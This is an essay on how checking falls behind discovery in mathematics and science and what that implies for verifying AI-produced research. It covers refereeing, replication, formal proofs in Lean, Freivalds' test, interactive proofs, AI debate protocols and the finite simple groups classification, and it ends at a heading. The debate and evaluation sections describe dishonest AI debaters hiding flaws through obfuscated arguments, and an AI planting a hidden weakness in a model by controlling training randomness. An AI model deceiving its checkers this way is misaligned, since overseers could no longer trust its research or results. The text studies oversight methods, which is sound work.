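# Verification crises in mathematics and science as precedents for checking AI research

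## What it means for checking to fall behind discovery

Verification means establishing that a claimed result is correct. In mathematics, someone other than the author usually reads the proof and looks for mistakes. In the experimental sciences, other people examine the methods and data, and sometimes repeat the study. Both kinds of checking are slow and depend on a fairly small number of people who know the subject well enough.

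AI systems now also produce research quickly, especially mathematical proofs. If they produce more than people can read, or if the work goes deeper than people can follow, it is unclear whether anyone can know that it is right. *Turing Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system for machine-checking research mathematics, starts from this concern. So does *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of an AI-guided project in analysis where verification, rather than finding proofs, was a principal bottleneck.

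### How mathematicians check a proof

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to a referee, an expert who judges whether the result is new, interesting and correct. A proof is self-contained, so in principle the referee can repeat the whole work by reading it. Few referees do this line by line. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors. They said that referees examine the key parts of an argument and anything suspicious, and trust much of the rest, partly because of the author's record. Often there is only one referee. Referees rarely find plain mistakes. More often they find a passage they don't understand, and the author then fills the gap or, occasionally, withdraws the paper. Greiffenhagen also cites a survey of 13 editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, in which only half expected referees to check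 every detail.

Referees have good reason to take shortcuts. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) recalls that refereeing a 104-page paper in his own field took weeks, even though he trusted the authors enough to skip some details. An expert recognises the standard steps and concentrates on whatever departs from them.

When checking falls behind discovery, errors survive in places that look routine. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published a paper in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, whose main result failed because of a mistake deep in the paper, in Proposition 4.5. Experts had found the result feasible. Nikolai Mnev found the mistake and told Biss and some specialists privately, but did not warn everyone else for about four years. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma (an intermediate result) in one of his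 own papers was wrong. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an essay on the history of refereeing, the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) writes that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

A seminar is a quicker but shallower test, since most of the audience wants the outline of the argument, not its details. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Many of the leading experts attended his three lectures. Granville, who was there, remembers that every step seemed either doable or plausible. During refereeing, questions from Nick Katz exposed a gap in one step, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. This was refereeing at its best, but Fukui points out that few papers get the best readers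 in the world and an audience waiting for the verdict.

Reuse is the slowest way to check a result. In Granville's experience, errors in widely used results usually surface when another researcher applies the result and derives something suspicious, and seldom because someone rereads the proof more carefully. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced that some gaps between neighbouring primes are as small as one likes compared with the average gap. They had only sketched a few technical lemmas, but these resembled known ones and people believed them. Granville and a colleague, Kannan Soundararajan, then built on the work and found they could prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 16 apart. This seemed too good to be true, so they went back over their steps and found a counterexample to one of the lemmas.

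Reuse exposes errors only in results that people use. The editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed trust the community to find the mistakes in important papers, but that doesn't cover unimportant ones. Reuse also depends on having enough readers. If the number of theorems grew tenfold while the number of mathematicians stayed the same, the average theorem would get about a tenth of the use, and an error in it would probably last longer.

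### How scientists check an experiment

An empirical result rests on data, so a reader cannot tell from the paper alone whether it is correct. A referee can object to the design, the statistics or the conclusions, but usually has to trust that the measurements happened as described. Even this limited check takes a long time. *Hold On Hope*, an analysis of cell biology journals, reports that the median time from submission to publication in *Nature Cell Biology* is more than a year, most of it before acceptance.

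Replication is the stronger check, in which other researchers repeat the study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. It can expose a fluke, or an effect that depended on something peculiar to the first laboratory. But it can take as many resources as the original study, and journals do not require it before they publish. In the replication crisis, other teams repeated published studies and many of the findings failed to recur, which showed how much referees had let through.

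A successful replication can also mislead. If a questionnaire does not measure what its designers think it measures, a second team that uses it will get the same wrong answer. Fukui observes that computers can re-run an analysis on open data but cannot determine whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to.

Evidence can also take a long time to arrive. *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, gives an example from astronomy, where confirming a correct idea could take decades or far longer. In the meantime, a better theory could make less accurate predictions than its rival, as Copernicus's model of circular orbits did.

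### Too many results, or results too hard

Checking can fall behind because a field produces papers faster than its checkers can check them. Suppose the field produces g papers a month and its checkers check v a month, with g larger than v. After t months the backlog is (g − v) × t papers, and a paper joining the end of the queue waits (g − v) × t / v months.

If a field produces 1,000 new papers a month and its checkers can manage 800, then after a year 2,400 papers are waiting, a queue of three months. This is annoying but bearable, and a quarter more checkers would stop the queue growing. If AI systems raised output to 10,000 papers a month with the same checkers, 110,400 papers would be waiting after a year, and clearing them would take eleven and a half years. Every further month of output would add almost another year to the wait. The field would need twelve and a half times as many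 checkers to keep up, or a filter that correctly disposed of nine papers in ten, which would leave 1,000 a month to check, as before.

Actual growth has been smaller than this, and uneven. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) compares journal submissions in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and 20% at those that had been receiving more than 1,500. arXiv, where researchers post papers before refereeing, received a record 26,000 in September 2025, according to Data & Society.

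Journals can respond by limiting which papers they check. Greiffenhagen found in a companion article that the top mathematics journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether a result matters, and send the paper for checking only if the experts think it does. The journals adopted this practice partly because submissions were rising. It works as long as there are easily recognized signs of which papers deserve the effort, and AI has made some of those signs less reliable. ArXiv's moderators used to skim abstracts, but they now receive fluent, well-referenced papers that are meaningless, and they often cannot identify them without careful reading.

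In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) considers an extreme case, an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct. Nobody knows which one is wrong, so anyone who wants to build on the theorems has to check all 100, and may still miss the error. One could object that the human literature is probably no better than 99% correct. Kontorovich answers that readers learn to judge human papers by their exposition and their handling of awkward cases, whereas 100 papers from one machine all look equally sound. He concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. That goes too far, since mathematicians have always built on a literature with errors in it. But the argument does show that higher accuracy does not by itself reduce the backlog of unchecked papers, because readers still need to know which results are safe to use.

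Checking also falls behind when results are too hard for the available checkers. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes slow and error-prone checking partly to a shortage of experts who can audit advanced proofs. The 104-page paper that Granville refereed relied on several hundred other pages, all from the previous five years, which a newcomer to the area would have had to learn first. Hiring more checkers does little unless they can follow the argument, and v is zero for a proof that nobody can follow.

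Difficulty is also easier to overlook than a long queue, which everyone can see. A referee who cannot quite follow a proof may still approve it because the authors are good and the result is plausible, so no queue forms. The detection rate, the share of the errors present that a checker finds, has then dropped, but nobody can see this in a journal's statistics.

### Generation, verification and digestion

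In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford in spring 2026, Tao divided solving a problem into three stages. Generation is finding a complete proof. Verification is making sure it has no errors. Digestion is understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how someone might have thought of them, and what other problems they can solve.

Until about 2025, Tao said, people did most of the work of generating, verifying and digesting proofs, and the three stages were about equally hard. Someone who had spent months finding a proof had usually checked and understood it along the way, so nobody needed to ask for verification or digestion separately. AI has made generation and verification much faster but has not sped up digestion.

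In some cases, the stages have sped up unevenly. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old optimization problem, and the model kept producing wrong proofs with useful pieces in them. He checked each attempt, fed the correct parts back, and reached a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

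Not every user does that work. People have begun to post AI-generated solutions on a website that collects the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a note that they have no time to check them. The list of solutions awaiting assessment used to hold one or two entries, but it held about 20 at the time of Tao's talk. Even correct solutions can be hard to learn from. One ten-page proof derived a standard theorem about primes from scratch without naming it, which made a minor step look central to the argument.

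Tao's test of a finished solution is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he spoke of 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, possibly not even the people who prompted the AI to write them, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He has since divided the work into five stages in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), ending with the slow absorption of a result into textbooks, and he expects a backlog to form before each stage after the first.

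### Formal proofs and proof assistants

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert can supply, while a formal proof includes every small logical step back to the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Formal proofs are written in a proof assistant, software that checks each step and either accepts it or reports an error. Most mathematicians who write them use a proof assistant called Lean. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final check, so users have to trust the kernel rather than the proof's author. Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean, instead of starting from the axioms every time.

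Formalizing proofs was long too laborious for everyday use. The Stanford student Panidapu writes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that formalizing one proof can take from a few weeks to more than a year. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not even *state* in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because the library lacked the definitions. AI that translates ordinary proofs into formal ones has quickly reduced the work required.

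A proof assistant checks the theorem as written, which may differ from the one its author meant. Kontorovich reprints a dialogue that Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000. A mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently large set of a certain kind contains three numbers of the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The computer answers yes, because d can be 0. The answer is logically correct, but the mathematician meant three different numbers. Leo de Moura, who started Lean, told the Stanford meeting that people will still have to check that formal statements match a paper's intended meaning.

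A formal proof can also be correct without being understood. In November 2026 Lean accepted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of primes, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. Tao would call a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even after formal verification. Fukui holds that people should still come to understand such a proof, but that they don't need to understand it to establish that the theorem is true. Fukui has the stronger position on whether anyone can know that a result is right, provided that people have agreed on the formal statement. Where there is no formal statement to agree on, people have to rely much more on understanding.

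### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some of it is mathematics, which a proof assistant such as Lean could check. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models and arguments about how more capable models would behave. A researcher might claim that a certain training method makes a model honest. There is no agreed formal statement of honesty for Lean to check, and an experiment shows only what the model did in the situations tested.

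If AI systems do this research, they could produce more results than checkers can handle, results that are too difficult to check, or both. An undetected error could also lead people to trust an AI system that they should not. The evidence on what happens when checking falls behind comes mainly from older episodes in mathematics and science, and four questions help to compare them. How long did checking take? How much expert time, money or computing did it require? What errors did it find, and were they repairable or did they invalidate the result? What ended the backlog? More referees, a shorter proof and a machine check are very different remedies, and some backlogs end only because people lose interest and stop checking.

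## When checking a result is easier than finding it

A referee usually knows about as much as the author. Computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps different problems take to solve, also covers cases where the producer of an answer has far more computing power than the checker. The checker can still be almost certain that the answer is right for some problems, but for others it needs help that the producer may be unable to give.

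### Certificates and the class NP

One example of the problem 3-SAT is deciding whether 300 on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list of 1,000. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography reduce to 3-SAT, as 许 (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

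There are 2^300 settings, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to try one by one. But if someone supplies a setting that works, a checker only has to go through the rules and look at 3,000 switch positions at most. The setting is a certificate, extra information that lets the checker confirm the answer without repeating the search.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody had proved this by late October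 2026. That month an OpenAI model disproved a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. 许 reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result does not show that P equals NP.

NP guarantees short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers. One working setting proves that a setting exists, but if none exists, nobody knows whether there is always a short proof of that. The claim that a research paper contains no errors resembles this "no" answer, because a single error refutes it but confirming it requires ruling out errors everywhere in the paper.

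### Freivalds' test

Sometimes a checker can manage without a certificate. Suppose someone multiplies two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and claims that the product is C. If each has n rows and n columns, the usual method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all. For n = 1,000 that is 10^9 multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check:

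1. Choose a list r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so the test takes about 3 × 10^6. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The checker chooses a list r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker sees the error. If r is (1, 0), both equal (19, 43) and the checker misses it. Of the four possible lists, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

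A wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors, and suppose its entry D_ij is not zero. The checker notices the error if the i-th number in Dr is not zero. Once every digit of r except the j-th is fixed, that number is some value s if the j-th digit is 0, and s + D_ij if it is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since the j-th digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the test catches the error with probability at least 1/2. A wrong product therefore passes twenty independent tests with probability at most 2^-20, about one in a million. The twenty tests take 6 × 10^7 multiplications, 6% of the number needed to multiply A and B directly.

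Spot checks are far less likely than Freivalds' test to catch an error. If one of a million entries is wrong, a checker who recalculates 20 at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. Freivalds' test covers every entry because each number in Cr combines a whole row of C. But the producer must not know r in advance, or they could choose errors that cancel out when multiplied by r.

### Interactive proofs

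In an interactive proof, the checker questions the producer, called the prover, and picks some of the questions at random. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two requirements. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a correct answer (completeness), and a cheating prover must have only a small chance of convincing the checker of a wrong one (soundness).

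This can fill the gap that certificates leave. Suppose a prover wants to show how many settings satisfy a list of rules. If the number is zero, no setting works. A small example has two switches, x and y, where 0 means off and 1 means on, and one rule, that at least one switch must be on. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when a setting satisfies the rule and 0 when it does not, and its values over the four settings add up to 3. A dishonest prover claims that they add up to 4.

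The checker asks for the total as a formula in x alone, with the results for both values of y added together. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2, a total of 3. To defend 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. The checker confirms that these add up to 4, then picks a random whole number for x from 0 to 100, say 5. A switch has no position 5, but the formulas still have values there. The prover's formula gives 11. The checker puts x = 5 into the original formula, adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 6, so it rejects the claim. The false formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0, so the prover had a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected.

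With 300 switches, the checker cannot compute that last sum alone, so it asks for a formula in the second switch, with the first fixed at 5. Each exchange turns a false claim about many switches into a false claim about one fewer, until the checker has only a single value to compute. More complicated rules give formulas of higher degree. Two different formulas can then agree at more points, so real protocols draw the random values from a much larger range.

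Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method for counting problems. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, which means that a polynomial-time checker with an untrusted prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These problems include perfect play in Go, if the number of moves is limited.

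However, the checker had to evaluate the formula at x = 5. A person can say whether an argument seems sound, but nobody has a formula for that judgment. Guan and colleagues therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. IP = PSPACE does not carry over to calculations that consult an arbitrary black box.

### Debate between AI systems

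*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that works with a black-box judge. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose Alice and Bob debate before a judge. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100 and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 100 rounds one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done only some additions and one easy test, but could not have counted the primes directly. With perfect play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any problem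 in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and a judge checks that step. For a calculation of about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it.

These results assume that one debater argues for the right answer, that both have unlimited computing power, and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worried most about the judge, since people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Their experiment avoided this problem by using a program as the judge. The program identified a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two opposing players chose which pixels to reveal. This shows that debate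 can help a weak judge, but we learn little from it about human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes, but it requires each application to supply figures for how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. It is hard to see how to obtain either figure for a check on alignment research.

### When nobody can find the flaw

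The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a lot. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument that both sides know is wrong but neither can locate the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. In a debate, Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to find a range that does contain one. He has to guess, and he will probably guess wrong and lose the debate.

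One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. This protects Bob but gives up much of the saving, because the full argument may be extremely long.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. Suppose one part in ten is false, nobody knows which, and Bob gives each part 90%. Hiding the flaw then gains Alice almost nothing. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, or by one point if she hides a flaw within that part in the same way.

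But an honest Alice can now lose with a correct argument if Bob puts low probabilities on many of its parts. To win reliably, she needs a stable argument, meaning that if each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one wrong study among those 50 would be enough, so ρ would be 50.

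Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turned this into a simpler protocol. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random to pursue. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a study that she has misreported. In a debate with five levels, where each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion pieces. If Alice is lying, each run gives Bob at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false piece, so 4,700 runs give him about a 99% chance of catching her. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

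That is encouraging for conclusions supported by more evidence than they need, but not for long chains of deduction. If an argument needs all of its parts, ρ equals the number of parts, and random sampling saves no work compared with checking every step. Most proofs are arguments of this kind, and so are many arguments that an AI system is safe.

Guan and colleagues drop the assumption that one of the AI systems is truthful. Their checker saves a copy of the AI's state, asks a question, restores the copy and asks another. The AI then has no memory of the first question, so it cannot tailor its second answer to it. In their largest test, which again used a digit classifier as the oracle, a direct calculation would have queried the oracle 67 million times, while the checker typically needed about 76 queries. The method works only if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction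 of the judgments are wrong, and if the AI cannot store earlier questions anywhere outside the restored state.

### What the checker still needs

Each of these methods starts from a precise claim. Freivalds' test confirms that C is the product of A and B, but it doesn't check whether multiplying them was the right calculation to do. Even specialists find it hard to be precise, including in mathematical theorems, the most checkable form of alignment research. The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, lists them as co-authors.

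The producer must also be able to supply the certificate. In the factoring example, Bob has excellent grounds for saying that the number is not prime but cannot produce a factor. An AI system might likewise be right about an experiment because of patterns it picked up in training, but be unable to give an argument that a person could follow.

Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to write down. For any set S of axioms for arithmetic, one can construct the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 symbols." If the sentence had such a proof, S would have proved a falsehood. Anyone who trusts S to prove only truths can therefore see in a few lines that the sentence is true. The sentence also has a proof in S that rules out each shorter candidate, but this proof has at least 10^100 symbols. Kurt Gödel announced the general result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. For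 any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length k in a stronger system but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one. So the length of a certificate depends on which axioms the checker accepts. Gödel's examples are artificial, but very long proofs also occur in practice, including a computer-generated one from 2016 that takes up 200 terabytes.

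Formal proofs are also longer than the prose they replace. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor and suggests that it is very large in complexity theory. A commenter there reports a factor of about 1,000 for some results on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At that rate, a 20-page argument would become 20,000 pages. The extra length matters less now that AI can write the formal proof and a kernel can check it.

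### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

Most research comes with neither a certificate nor a formal statement. While leading alignment work at OpenAI, Jan Leike nevertheless argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this holds for many tasks, "including alignment research". If so, people could leave much of the research to AI and spend their time judging it.

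In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Reviewers who agree may also have missed the same error.

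Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince others. That is a fair point, but human researchers rarely try to hide flaws from their readers, and Leike concedes that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

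The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the principle that checking is easier than finding rests on a biased sample. NP is by definition a class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so it cannot show that answers are easy to check in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. He expects trouble wherever a checker has to rule out every possible flaw, especially if someone has hidden one. He says it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure.

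One reply was that the checker can refuse hard cases. If it is unclear whether a submitted program will stop, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously will. Also, a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and other AI systems can do that. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the cases in which this doesn't work. His opponent suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known, such as when an attacker can demonstrate the security hole by breaking in.

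Wentworth is right about a checker working alone, and Leike largely concedes this in his own exceptions. The question is more open when the checker has AI help, but obfuscated arguments show that such help can fail even when everyone knows there is a flaw. Sending work back is safer, but it means also rejecting correct work that arrives without a usable certificate, just as prover-estimator debate rejects correct arguments that are unstable. This is becoming less of a problem in mathematics, because AI can increasingly supply a formal proof on request. It could remain a serious problem for hard-to-supervise tasks, where there is no clear test of success and human judgment errs systematically.

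## The classification of finite simple groups

Most proofs fail if a single step fails, so very long proofs are a worry. The classification of finite simple groups is probably the longest proof people have ever written. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it over 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, and until October 2026 nobody had checked all of it, by hand or by machine.

### Groups and the list

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the AI company Axiom Math's account of its own check of the proof, gives the rotations of a cube as an example. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. One rotation followed by another is again one of the 24, and every rotation has an inverse that undoes it.

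The group of the cube's rotations can be broken down into smaller groups. The cube has three axes, each joining the centres of two opposite faces. Every rotation rearranges these axes in one of six ways, and the six rearrangements form a group. Four of the rotations (a half-turn about each axis, and no turn at all) leave every axis where it was. These four form a normal subgroup, meaning a smaller group made up of all the members of the larger one that look like "no change" in some coarser description, here one that records only the positions of the axes. The group of six and the group of four can both be broken down further, until only groups with two or three elements are left.

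A simple group can't be split into smaller groups this way, because its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the trivial one, which contains only the operation that changes nothing. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron, the solid with twelve pentagonal faces, form a simple group. Every finite group is built from simple groups, much as every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes.

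The theorem lists all the finite simple groups:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a wheel with five spokes;
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps (the dodecahedron's group is the one for five objects);
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, built over finite number systems;
- 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

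PSL₂(7) is a small group of Lie type. Its 168 elements are the two-by-two matrices of integers modulo 7 with determinant 1, where a matrix and its negative count as the same element.

### How a hundred people wrote the proof

Proving that the list is complete is hard. Suppose a group is missing, and let G be the smallest such group. Every simple group that occurs in a smaller part of G must then be on the list, so we know a good deal about G's structure. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in a 255-page paper, that every simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. G therefore contains an involution, an operation like a half-turn that returns everything to its starting position when done twice.

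In 1954, Richard Brauer proposed studying the centralizer of an involution, which consists of the elements that commute with it (combining the two in either order gives the same result). Brauer and Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can share a given centralizer. The plan was to go through every possible centralizer and show that any simple group with that centralizer was already on the list. Sometimes this turned up a new group instead. In 1965, Zvonimir Janko started from one candidate centralizer and found a sporadic group with 175,560 elements, the first new sporadic group in nearly a century.

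In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a program that divided the remaining work into cases and identified which ones existing papers already covered and which were still open. Contributors told the historians Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, that the plan had seemed good but completely unrealistic. Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress, and the work went surprisingly fast. In June 1976 Jon Alperin wrote to Feit of a feeling "that the ball game is over".

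People made mistakes in the classification, and at least one led to a false theorem. In a series of papers, Thompson had listed the simple groups of a certain type, and this work became the model for much of what followed. In the last paper of the series, *Nonsolvable Finite Groups All of Whose Local Subgroups Are Solvable, VI*, Thompson (1974) reported that his earlier treatment of one case was faulty and had missed a simple group. He corrected the argument and added the group to the list.

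Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was finished. He dated its completion to February 1981 in a passage that Elwes (2006) quotes in *An enormous theorem*. Elwes adds that many people within the subject were sceptical. In 1985, Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* reported to a wider public that the proof was 15,000 pages long.

### The quasithin gap

The sceptics were right, though few of them could have said where the problem was. Part of Gorenstein's program sorts groups by a number e(G), which roughly measures how many independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order fit inside certain subgroups connected with the prime 2. When e(G) is 3 or more, mathematicians can analyse G through its odd primes. When e(G) is 2, the quasithin case, G has too few such elements for those methods to work.

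Geoffrey Mason had taken on this case and written a manuscript of about 800 pages. Gorenstein counted the case as done, but Mason never finished or published the manuscript. Some mathematicians knew about the gap. Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in an interview after he received the 2003 Abel Prize that he had argued about it with group theorists for years. They would tell him that it wasn't a gap, just something nobody had written up yet, and refer him to the incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the proof, later wrote that in the mid-1990s he often called the classification a theorem while knowing that formally it wasn't one.

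Experts had understandable reasons to let this stand. The rest of the program had worked, Mason's partial results pointed to the expected groups, and nobody thought this case would produce a new one. Finishing it meant years of work to confirm what everybody already believed. Many group theorists had also moved to other subjects once the classification was considered complete, so fewer people were left who could do the work.

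Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the quasithin case in 2004, twenty-one years after the classification was announced as complete. Their proof takes up two volumes and 1,221 pages, about 8% of the length of the whole classification proof. It turned up no new simple group, so the experts had guessed the answer correctly but badly misjudged the work needed to prove it. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that the original papers had left out.

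### Rewriting the proof while its authors are alive

Another weakness of the 1983 proof was that hardly anyone could find their way around it. It was spread across some 500 articles, written for different purposes and with different definitions, often before there was any overall plan. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to write a second-generation proof in a single series of books, starting from a stated list of background results. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described the project when it was part way through. The tenth volume came out in 2023, and the series was still unfinished in August 2026.

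The rewriting has at least given the proof new readers. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) names eighteen people who found mistakes in the new volumes, including Thompson and Alperin. But such readers will not be available indefinitely. Alperin died in 2025 and Janko in 2022. Aschbacher was born in 1944 and Solomon in 1948. Remmert and Waldecker have been interviewing the surviving contributors and collecting their papers.

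The historian Alma Steingart argued in 2012 that this matters more than it would for an ordinary theorem. In her account, group theorists convinced each other mostly in person, at conferences and through teaching, and the printed papers were a kind of shorthand for arguments the community already knew. She called the resulting threat "uninvention": if the community disappeared, the papers would remain but nobody would know how to put them together. Remmert and Waldecker likewise write that around 1980 "the community agreed" that the work was done, and that Gorenstein was the authority the others trusted to say so.

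Mathematicians accepted the theorem partly on social grounds. Nobody had read the whole proof, so everyone relied on what other people told them about the parts they had not read. Those people did have evidence, because they had worked through hundreds of cases, and the groups they found were either already known or became well-studied additions to the list. But the community couldn't tell a finished case from an unfinished one, since a trusted colleague's manuscript looked much like a proof to people who hadn't read it. For twenty-one years, the theorem was well supported but lacked a proof.

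### Machine checks of Feit–Thompson

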